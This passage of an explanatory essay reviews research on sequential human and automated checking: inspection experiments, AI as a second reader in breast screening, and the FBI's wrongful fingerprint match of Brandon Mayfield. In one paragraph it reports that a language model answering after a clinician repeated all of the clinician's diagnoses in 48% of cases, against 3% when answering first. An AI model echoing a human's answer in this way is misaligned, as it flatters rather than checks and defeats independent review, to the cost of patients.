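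Skitka also tested different training and prompts. Students who learned that people over-rely on automation, and how the two kinds of error arise, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help significantly (3.31), and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. No form of training reduced omission errors. When the machine gives no alert, people have to keep checking the instruments without being prompted.

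### One inspector after another

When two people inspect in sequence, the designer can choose whether to show the later inspector the earlier one's results. Cymek and Manzey (2022) compared both arrangements in a task where people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises the results. Neither inspector loafed when the earlier results were hidden. Later inspectors who could see that the earlier one was highly reliable checked much less and found fewer defects, and they did not put the saved effort into the job that was theirs alone. Pairs still found more defects than single inspectors under both arrangements.

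People seem to respond more to how reliable a partner turns out to be than to what they are told about the partner. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek describes, people checking after a highly reliable reviewer spent less time and missed more errors, but people checking after a less reliable one did not. In another experiment, people searched ultrasound images of a copper part for flaws after an earlier inspector had found only 66% of them. Those who were told that the inspector was highly experienced found as many flaws as those who were not.

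Cymek then tested whether the 2022 results held when people had only one job. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them, and ignored the letter F. In the blind version, 20 people worked alone and 40 worked as earlier or later inspectors. All three groups searched for about the same length of time and covered about the same amount of each image.

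People working alone found 39.8% of the targets and pairs found 70.9%. The two inspectors in a pair missed the same targets about as often as chance would predict. Individually, the earlier inspectors found 49.7% and the later ones 45.6%, and if their misses were independent, pairs would find about 73%, close to the actual result. Using the 39.8% rate for both inspectors would predict only 63.7%, but members of pairs happened to find somewhat more targets individually than people working alone. Several participants found each target, so none was impossible to see, and many of the misses may have been momentary lapses that occurred independently in each person. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

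In the nonblind version, later inspectors saw the earlier inspectors' marks and searched each image for less time. They recorded about as many targets as the earlier inspectors and fewer false alarms. The similar number of targets does not show that they searched equally well, because they could see their partner's marks. The pairs again found more targets than people working alone.

Hiding the results therefore seems to keep checkers' effort up in these tasks, though it may not do so everywhere. In the nurse trial, early-career nurses seemed to loaf even as first checkers.

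### Inspecting after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) replaced the earlier inspector with a machine. Students looked for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others received boards on which a robot arm called Panda had supposedly already marked the defects, and had to find any it had missed. The robot's inspections were staged, but no participant expressed doubts about them.

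The analysis covered 42 people. The session had four blocks of 24 defects each and lasted about 90 minutes. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks and missed five in the last. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, while people working after the robot found 3.30. Because the robot missed nothing in the earlier blocks, the experiment cannot show when attention began to slip.

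Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, spent similar amounts of time on it, and gave similar ratings of their effort and sense of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept moving the viewing window over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed.

The human check was still useful despite the reduced attention. The robot missed 5.2% of the 96 defects. If people left its correct marks in place, only about 1.8% remained undetected after their check. That figure would have been about 0.8% if they had been as attentive as people working alone. The reduced attention therefore roughly doubled the number of missed defects, but human and robot together still missed far fewer than a person alone, who missed about 20%.

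The evidence for the gap is weaker than it first appears, because the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. People may also have relaxed because a teammate shared the job (social loafing) or because the marks had always been right (automation bias), and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Doing so would require another group that saw identical marks but believed they came from a person.

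### Three ways to miss the same error

A person who accepts a machine's mistake may never have looked at the relevant information, may have looked without taking it in, or may have noticed the conflict and trusted the machine anyway. Counting missed errors cannot distinguish these cases, because the outcome is the same in each.

For *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch trained engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. A computer diagnosed faults, and the students could open the underlying readings to check each diagnosis. After many correct diagnoses, the computer gave a wrong one. Eighteen students followed the wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, but the other 11 had, and followed it even though the readings clearly contradicted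 it.

Students who caught the mistake spent much longer on readings that contradicted the computer. Students who opened contradictory readings but still missed the mistake spent no longer than usual on them, which suggests that they never noticed the conflict.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked the student what the computer had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings compared. Manzey and colleagues concluded that all three mechanisms can lead people to follow wrong advice. The table shows how the measurements distinguish the three. The word "probably" in the table marks an inference based on the expectation that someone who notices a conflict would pause over it.

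| Mechanism | Opened every necessary reading? | Slowed down at the conflict? | Could report the conflict afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking less | No | Not applicable if unopened | No |
| Looking without attention | Yes | No | No |
| Noticing the conflict but trusting the machine | Yes | Probably | Yes |

In the chemical plant, people with partners opened fewer readings, so they clearly looked less. The circuit-board results are consistent with people looking without paying attention, but nobody asked the participants what they had seen, so that remains an interpretation. Skitka's crew experiment recorded only responses, so any of the three explanations could account for its commission errors.

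A supervisor who records only which readings people open will detect the first problem but miss the other two. Rewarding people for opening more readings could even lead them to click without paying attention. Exposing people to the machine's failures is more promising. In earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues review, people checked an automated diagnosis less thoroughly if they had never seen the system fail in training. In their own second experiment, a failure affected people more strongly than a run of correct advice.

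### From students to professionals, and from robots to AI

Most of these participants were students who worked for between 48 minutes and two hours on a task they had just learned. The pilot studies show that professionals also make automation errors, but not whether they loaf as much when they have a partner. Professionals have more to lose from a missed failure and more skill in finding it, but people in a laboratory know they are being watched. The researchers who ran the circuit-board experiment predict, in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. That is plausible, but they have not measured it, and they call for field tests with skilled workers.

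Real failures are also much rarer than those planted in experiments. One simulated mammogram in ten contained a target, while Cymek puts the typical rate in real screening at three to five cancers per thousand women. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and a worker who has not seen the machine fail for months has little reason to expect a failure.

Recent studies of AI partners offer mixed evidence. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) examined how students used language models on individual and team assignments. Students ran tests to check the work in 33.2% of cases on individual assignments, but in only 13.8% on team ones. Among students who had used a model, the rates were 59.5% and 20.5%. Students may have assumed that a teammate would do the testing. But the assignments also differed in other ways, and if one member tests the code for everybody, a lower individual rate need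 not mean that more errors get through.

Working with an AI does not necessarily make people feel less responsible. In the first experiment of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people judged how responsible they would be for a moral failure by their team. They rated themselves 47.8 on average when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was human. These ratings are weak evidence of how carefully people would check, though, since the students who inspected boards after the robot also felt responsible and still found fewer defects.

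How the AI presents its answer may matter too. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites two studies in which people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. That would be a reasonable way to save time if the AI were always right when confident, but otherwise its confident errors would get the least scrutiny.

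## An AI as the second reader of mammograms

Some of the largest tests of an AI as a second checker have been in breast screening. It is also a good place to count misses, because a cancer that the readers overlook is usually found within a few years. In most European programmes, two people read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* calls this the European standard, whereas American clinics normally use one reader. Double reading needs many specialists, and Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. This shortage is a large part of the reason for interest in giving one of the two readings to an AI.

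### Whether the second reader knows the first answer

Two readers do not necessarily check a mammogram independently, because some screening centres show the second reader the first reader's decision, while others hide it. European guidelines used to recommend hiding it but now make no recommendation. British software lets second readers choose to see the first decision.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not, using records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. Among women attending their first screening, second readers recalled 74.7% of those the first reader had recalled if they could see that decision, and 69.8% if they could not. They recalled about 2.3% of the women the first reader had cleared, whether or not they could see the decision. Second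 readers therefore seem to copy some recalls but not clearances, perhaps because first readers clear about 95% of women, so the second reader learns very little from a clearance.

Copying a recall decision does particular harm at centres that arbitrate only disagreements, because a woman whom both readers wrongly recall goes straight to further tests. At centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% at other centres. The two groups caught almost the same share of cancers (82.4% and 82.6%). But centres were not randomly assigned to hide decisions, and first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that did. First readers have no earlier decision to copy, so at least part of the difference probably comes from the centres themselves.

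A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues describe found that blinding the second reader to the first reader's answer had a larger effect on missed cancers. Screening caught 83% of cancers with blinding and 76% without it, though blinding also led to more false alarms. In that study, any disagreement led to a recall, without arbitration. Hiding the first answer may therefore matter more for catching cancers when one reader's decision is enough to recall a woman.

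### Three different jobs for an AI

News reports about "AI reading mammograms" often run together three arrangements, which differ in how independent the AI and the human readers are:

- **Independent reader.** The AI replaces one of the two people. It reads the images without knowing the other reader's decision, and a disagreement goes to arbitration.
- **Triage.** The AI scores each examination, and the score determines whether one person or two will read it.
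- **Marks for the reader.** The AI highlights suspicious areas, and a person looks at these before deciding.

Only the first arrangement uses the AI as an independent check. With triage, a cancer that the AI scores as low-risk also loses its second human reader, so one mistake weakens two checks. Triage may also affect the remaining reader. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that people may shift their threshold for recalling a woman when they know that the mammograms they are reading include more cancers than usual. With marks, the person's reading is a primed check, and the marks may direct their attention to a cancer or away from one.

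### The MASAI trial

The best-known trial, MASAI, used triage and marks together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software sorted examinations for reading by one or two radiologists and supported them in detecting cancers.

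The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI workflow noninferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that standard. The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

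Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer that screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the group without AI, while the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared at a later screening or never caused any trouble. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of the trial, which found that AI reduced the reading workload by 44.3%.

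This is strong evidence for the workflow as a whole, but almost no evidence about independence. The AI both sorted the cases and helped people read them, so the trial cannot separate the effects of those two changes. It also cannot show what would happen if a radiologist and an AI each read the images without knowing the other's answer.

### What an AI adds to one human reader

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI as an independent reader on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The AI's decisions were compared with those the human readers had made at the time. The study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found between screenings (interval cancers) and at the next screening round three years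 later, so even perfect readers could not have caught them all. The first human reader had flagged 43.7% of the women with cancer, and the AI flagged 54.1%. The AI cleared slightly fewer of the women without cancer, 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

For double-checking, the more useful figure is how many cancers the AI finds that the first reader missed. Together, the first reader and the AI flagged 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.5 to 8.7 for two human readers. By the end of follow-up, 17.3 women per 1,000 had a cancer, so two human readers flagged about half of the cancers, while the first reader and the AI flagged 59%. If their misses had been independent, the first reader and the AI would have flagged 74%. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.6 between their misses. The AI caught 54% of all cancers but only about 27% of those the first reader had missed.

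That is still much better than the second human reader, who caught about 11% of the cancers the first reader had missed. The mixed pair found 231 cancers that the two people missed, and missed 40 that they found. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends that every hospital make a case-by-case comparison of this kind before it adopts a model. The comparison somewhat favours the AI because it recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader, and a reader who recalls more women will usually find more cancers. At four of the five services, the second human reader could see the first reader's decision, so the second reading there was not blind.

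### Whether the same cancers are hard for both

Much of the correlation comes from cancers that hardly anyone could have seen. Google's system flagged 91.3% of the cancers that NHS screening had found, but only 25.0% of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers grow after the screening, and others are too faint to act on. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 17% of the cases showed a cancer that readers should have caught, another 22% showed a small but significant sign, and 41% showed nothing. A different AI had marked the correct place in 35% of the cases and the wrong place in another 24%.

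Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, asked more directly whether cancers that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. They studied 729 Australian women with cancer whose previous mammograms two radiologists had cleared. A panel re-examined those mammograms and classed about a quarter of the cancers as missed, meaning they had been visible and the original readers should have acted on them. Two AI models had sensitivities of 83% and 80% on the missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% on the rest. The models also did worse when two radiologists disagreed about a cancer's location. The better model caught 95.5% of cancers when the radiologists' outlines matched almost perfectly and 90.8% when they matched poorly.

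Both results suggest that the cancers people miss are also harder for an AI, but only slightly. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that adding an AI to two radiologists could catch about 80% of the cancers that double reading now misses, which looks much too optimistic. The models did better on a different group of cancers, which the panel could not see on the earlier images even when they knew the final diagnosis. An AI could hardly find more than 80% of those on the same earlier images. The models were probably reading the later mammograms, on which screening did find the cancers. If so, the study shows that a cancer overlooked in one round tends to be slightly harder for an AI in the next, but it does not show how many an AI would have caught the first time. The 25% from the NHS study is a better guide, because there the AI read the same images as the people who had missed the cancers.

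### How arbitration lost most of the extra cancers

A correct recall by the AI helps a woman only if the arbitrators accept it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured how often arbitrators do so. The study, a companion to the one by Kelly and colleagues, began with 50,000 women from two London services, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions. The two original human readers made the first decisions in one arm, and Google's AI replaced the second reader in the other. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each service's usual rules. One service sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall.

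The arbitrators first looked at the current mammograms and any earlier ones. They then saw the original readers' opinions, or one reader's opinion beside the AI's marks. They always knew which opinion came from the AI. None of their decisions affected the women's care, since the screenings had taken place years before.

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers. Specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% with two human readers. Both results met the noninferiority test, which allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. The AI halved the number of first-stage human readings for the women it could assess. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at one service and 44% at the other, if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

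The published percentages can be turned back into numbers of women, which show what arbitration did to the AI's contribution.

| | Two people: flagged by either | Two people: recalled after arbitration | Person and AI: flagged by either | Person and AI: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
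| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,600 | about 5,300 | about 1,400 |

Before arbitration, the pair that included the AI had flagged 124 of the later cancers (those in the second and third rows), 73 more than the two people had. After arbitration, it had flagged only 10 more. The AI's readings had differed usefully from the first reader's, but the people who settled the disagreements discarded most of that benefit.

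Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly recalled. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next round. But the arbitrators also reviewed 3,124 cases in which the AI had recalled a woman without cancer, and they correctly overruled it in 2,307 of them. They therefore removed about 25 false alarms for every correct recall they overruled. More than nine in ten of all arbitrated cases involved no cancer, so an arbitrator who doubted the AI was usually right.

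The AI also hadn't always found the cancer in the women it correctly recalled. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of these, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were looking at healthy tissue and had good reason to reject the mark. In another 20 it had marked both the cancer and something else, and in 4 it had marked only one of several cancers. In the remaining 24, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else, but the arbitrators still decided against recall.

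One possible reason is that the AI did not use earlier mammograms. About three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier image available, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, so a slow-growing cancer may look safe to someone comparing the two images. The AI also gave no reasons and did not show a confidence level for each mark.

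In Google's own account of the work, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) call for research on building experts' trust and making the AI's results easier to explain. Better explanations might help arbitrators tell the 24 well-marked cancers from the false alarms. If arbitrators simply trusted the AI more, they would let through more of both. Warren and colleagues also mention recalling a woman without arbitration when the AI is very confident, but they did not test this.

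Replacing a reader with the AI also shifts much of the work to arbitration. The number of arbitrations rose by 142% (from 891 to 2,158) at the service that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the other. A change in equipment or patients can add to this load. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background on new cases at two London services, it at first flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold using images from years earlier and had to change it after about two weeks. If the AI had been in use, arbitrators would have had to review the extra cases.

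### Whether readers doubt an AI more than a colleague

Arbitrators in the London study always knew which opinion was the AI's, so the study cannot show whether they would have treated the same marks differently if a person had made them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. An AI or one of five radiologists read the mammograms first. One of four other radiologists then saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. The researchers randomised whether the first reader was a person or the AI, and whether the second reader was told which.

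The odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. Telling second readers who had read first also raised the share of first-reader errors they corrected, from 13.6% to 19.1%. Most of the extra corrections removed the AI's false alarms, but second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. The published breakdown shows no other dismissed cancers, which would mean that second readers never rejected a colleague's correct finding.

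That pattern resembles the arbitration results, and it suggests that people are less willing to accept a finding from a machine than from a person. This may be sensible, since this AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists, and the second readers had seen a summary of its performance. Their closer scrutiny did not make up for the false alarms, and final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time after an AI reading, compared with 85.0% after a human one.

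### A third look after both people have finished

The GEMINI study, by de Vries and colleagues, kept both human readers and added Mia, an AI from another company, as an extra check. It included 10,889 women screened in north-east Scotland in 2023. Two people read each examination and completed any arbitration before anyone saw the AI's result. If the AI flagged for recall a woman whom the people had cleared, human reviewers looked at her images again with the AI's marks.

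The AI flagged 1,345 cases that human readers had cleared. Reviewers recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra check found 10.4% more. Arbitrators had already reviewed four of the 11 cases without the AI's help and decided against recall. A second arbitration with new information can evidently catch some cancers that the first one missed.

No one yet knows how many cancers it failed to recover. Reviewers dismissed 1,290 of the AI's flags, just over half of them because the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram. The London arbitrators may have dismissed some real cancers for the same reason. Reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the flagged examinations and recalled fewer than 1% of the women in that group. This may only mean that most of the false alarms were obvious. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the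 three years of follow-up that will show how many of the women whose flags were dismissed had cancer.

GEMINI's headline result also combines a live test with a simulation. The extra cancers were found in the live test, but the saving of up to 31% in reading work was simulated by assuming that the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed to clear a woman. First readers weren't working under that arrangement, and they might read more or less carefully if they knew that only a machine would check the case.

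### When readers see the AI's answer first

In the arbitration studies, people rejected an AI that was right, but in other experiments they accepted one that was wrong, usually when they saw its answer before giving their own. The best-known example in mammography is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI but was actually chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

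| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost nearly half its accuracy. The experiment measured how people reacted to bad advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages are not estimates of what happens in a clinic.

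Newer experiments show the same tendency, with more variation in which readers defer to the AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without an AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. Each of these percentages is based on only 30 readings.

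Wrong advice can also change what doctors decide to do for a patient without changing how they classify the image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists saw misleading risk estimates beside breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they put in the correct category of suspicion, they still followed the AI to the wrong next step for the patient. An audit that compared only the recorded categories would have counted those cases as successful independent judgements.

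Training does not seem to be enough to prevent this. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians with 20 hours of instruction in using AI still lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a language model gave them wrong recommendations.

Radiologists deferred to a fake AI in Dratsch's experiment and overruled a good one in London, but they were working under different conditions. Dratsch's participants had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and had no one else's opinion to compare with the eleventh. The London arbitrators had looked at the images before they saw the AI's marks, often knew that a colleague had cleared the case, and met false alarms far more often than cancers. The Berlin experiments on inspection also found that people adjust their effort to how reliable a partner proves to be. In breast screening, that adjustment is a poor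 guide to the rare cases that matter, because an AI can be wrong in most of its disagreements with a person and still be the only reader to have found a particular cancer.

The person can also influence the AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* describes a follow-up analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which a language model and a clinician each listed possible diagnoses. When the model answered after the clinician, its list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. Google's mammography system cannot copy a human reader in this way, because it receives only the images.

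## Fingerprint and face matches that people confirm after a computer search

In the London screening study, people often overruled a machine that was right. When police search a database for the owner of a fingerprint or a face, the opposite mistake, accepting a machine's wrong suggestion, can put an innocent person in jail. The best-documented case is from 2004, when the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a terrorist attack in Spain. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reconstructed the case in a 2006 report, *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*.

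### How four experts matched the wrong man

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of them to the FBI. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven points on one print where a ridge ends or splits, and had a computer search files covering more than 47 million people for similar patterns. The program returned 20 candidates from the criminal file. Mayfield, whose prints were in that file because of a teenage arrest that led to nothing, ranked fourth. Green concluded that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger and, following normal practice, did not examine the remaining candidates.

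FBI procedure required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract. Massey agreed with Green on 19 March, and Wieners then reviewed the result and also agreed. The upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield's finger, which gave Wieners "heartburn from the get-go". Green said this part came from a separate touch, and Wieners accepted that explanation. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither finished the comparison.

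On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident", although they had not found out why the Spanish result was negative. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. The court then appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, whom Mayfield's lawyers had picked from three names recommended by the FBI laboratory. Moses testified on 19 May that the print was Mayfield's. That same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left jail the next day, after two weeks, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

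| Person | What they did | What they knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Compared the print with the computer's candidates | The computer had selected them as similar |
| Massey | Verified the match | Green had declared a match |
| Wieners | Reviewed the match without a full examination | Green and Massey had agreed |
| A second unit chief | Checked the format of the written report | The laboratory had a verified match |
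| Moses | Examined the prints for the court | The FBI had identified Mayfield |

### Why a large database produces convincing wrong answers

When detectives already suspect someone for other reasons, that person's fingerprint is very unlikely to resemble the one from the crime scene just by chance. A chance resemblance is much less surprising after a database search, because the search picks out people whose prints look similar.

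If one person in 100 million has a finger similar enough to a particular smudged print to mislead an examiner, a single suspect has a one in 100 million chance of being such a person. In a database of 47 million people, the chance of at least one such person is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^47,000,000, or about 37%, and a good search program will put that person near the top of its list. The danger is greatest when the true source is missing from the database, as Daoud was, because then every candidate is wrong.

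A member of the panel that reviewed the FBI's mistake told the Office of the Inspector General that 25 to 30 other wrong identifications had come up during 14 years on a certification board. All but one had started with a computer search. Nobody knows what share of all identifications start that way, so these cases don't give an error rate for searches, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

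Even so, Mayfield's fingerprint was unusually similar to Daoud's. Ten features of the crime-scene print were consistent with both men's fingerprints in position, direction and the number of ridges between features. The investigators found no earlier report of prints from different people sharing more than eight or nine such features.

Green then marked five more features that had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. The investigators concluded that he had read them into blurred parts of the print after seeing Mayfield's. Green also changed the type or position of five of the seven features originally marked for the search, each time bringing them closer to Mayfield's print. Four of those five original readings turned out to be correct. Seeing Mayfield's print was enough to sway Green, without a colleague suggesting an answer.

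### What each confirmation was worth

Four experts had now agreed, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it might seem. Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies here as well, since some false candidates are much harder to reject than others. If an examiner wrongly confirms one false candidate in 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, four examiners will all wrongly confirm the same candidate one time in a trillion. But if half of all examiners would accept this particular lookalike, four of them would all accept it one time in 16, even if they had never heard of each other.

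Each of the later experts knew that someone had already declared a match. Wieners admitted that respect for Green and Massey had biased the review. An international panel convened by the FBI concluded that knowledge of Green's answer had "tainted" the later examinations, in a laboratory where "[t]o disagree was not an expected response".

The Office of the Inspector General was more cautious and found too little evidence that open verification had caused this error, partly because Massey declined an interview and had not written down any reasoning. It also gave weight to the agreement of Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to offend. His agreement is a good reason not to blame office pressure alone, but it does little to show that knowing the answer did no harm, because he knew it too. Moses later recalled that after he found eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the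 Bureau's identification".

Wieners had not had to settle a single dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming a unit chief in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been so careful that verifiers had nothing to object to, or the verifiers may have been willing to agree with almost anything. Constant agreement is consistent with both explanations, and the only way to tell them apart is to plant known errors and see whether verifiers catch them.

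Once the FBI examiners had Daoud's prints as well as Mayfield's, they no longer agreed. Some thought the print was Mayfield's, some thought it was Daoud's, and others suspected it was two prints overlaid. The laboratory first declared the print useless for identification and did not attribute it to Daoud until July. This suggests that examiners had confirmed the match to Mayfield partly because he was the only candidate they had seen.

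The Spanish police also had unanimous support for their answer, from three internal groups and an outside expert, but other kinds of evidence made their case stronger. They had found Daoud's name in documents at the site where suspects in the bombing had blown themselves up, not by searching for a similar fingerprint. Daoud's finger also accounted for the troublesome upper left part of the print, and his thumb matched a second print on the same bag.

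### What laboratories changed

The FBI now makes examiners complete and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any known print, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). This rule is meant to prevent Green's mistake. Examiners can still change their minds after seeing a candidate, but there is a record of what they first saw in the crime-scene print.

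The laboratory also introduced blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion, and revised the procedure in April 2011. But a verifier who receives one crime-scene print and one suspect's print can guess that somebody thinks they match. An internal review therefore proposed one blind check per laboratory report, with decoy prints in each package and no matching print in up to 10% of packages. The Office of the Inspector General objected that verifiers would recognise the blind check and might relax on the others. It wanted a small share of all verifications to be decoys, chosen by someone other than the first examiner. One of its consultants doubted that laboratories could find enough close lookalikes to use. This is a serious problem because an easy decoy tests only whether the verifier is paying attention.

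Two of its other recommendations dealt more directly with cases like Mayfield's. It recommended a second independent verification whenever the evidence is a single print and the suspect came from a database search. It also recommended that labs stop treating a verifier's refusal to confirm a match as a dispute for a supervisor to resolve, since the verifier might be persuaded to agree. New examiners could start the examination over instead.

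By 2011 the FBI had acted on most of the 18 recommendations, sometimes through procedures it designed itself. But it still called verifications "independent" when the second examiner knew the first result. American laboratories generally require a second examiner to check matches, but only some require this for other conclusions, so a mistaken exclusion is less likely to be checked than a mistaken match.

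### What tests of verification have measured

Tests in which researchers know the right answers are fairly reassuring about the value of a second examiner. In a large test reported in 2011, examiners compared fingerprints chosen to resemble the results of searching more than 58 million people's records. They declared a match for 0.1% of the pairs that came from different people and wrongly ruled out 7.5% of the true matches. Only five examiners made a false match, whereas 85% wrongly ruled out at least one true match. By comparing different examiners' answers on the same pairs, the researchers estimated that a blind second check would have caught every false match and most of the wrong exclusions.

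In another study, 92 examiners with more than a year's experience made 5,861 identifications during training exercises, and 61 were wrong. Fifty-nine of these were clerical errors, which a second person should catch easily. Sixteen reviewers then examined the wrong identifications and confirmed none of them.

Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014) came closer to comparing blind with open verification in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*. They tested 109 examiners on 80 prints and passed the resulting false matches to other examiners. In some cases they presented the match as already verified and asked for a second verification. In a talk transcribed in Crime Scene Investigator Network's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?*, Cerchiai reported that nobody confirmed any of the errors.

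So examiners do not simply sign whatever a colleague has signed. But if no error gets through under either arrangement, the study cannot show whether blinding helps. The prints came from only ten known sources, so a wrong candidate whose print was as similar as Mayfield's was unlikely to turn up. People taking a test may also expect traps they would not expect at work.

The FBI had new examiners, who did not know the original conclusions, re-examine 16 prints from past cases that its laboratory had identified through database searches from digital images alone. They confirmed all 16. Even if one in six such identifications were wrong, a sample this small would contain no errors about 5% of the time. Shared errors have also occurred outside the Mayfield case. An FBI unit chief testified about a wrong identification in 1999 that the verifier had also made, and that was discovered only when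 the first examiner was preparing for trial.

None of these studies measures how much blinding helps when a search returns a very close lookalike, which is when blinding would matter most.

### The European two-person rule

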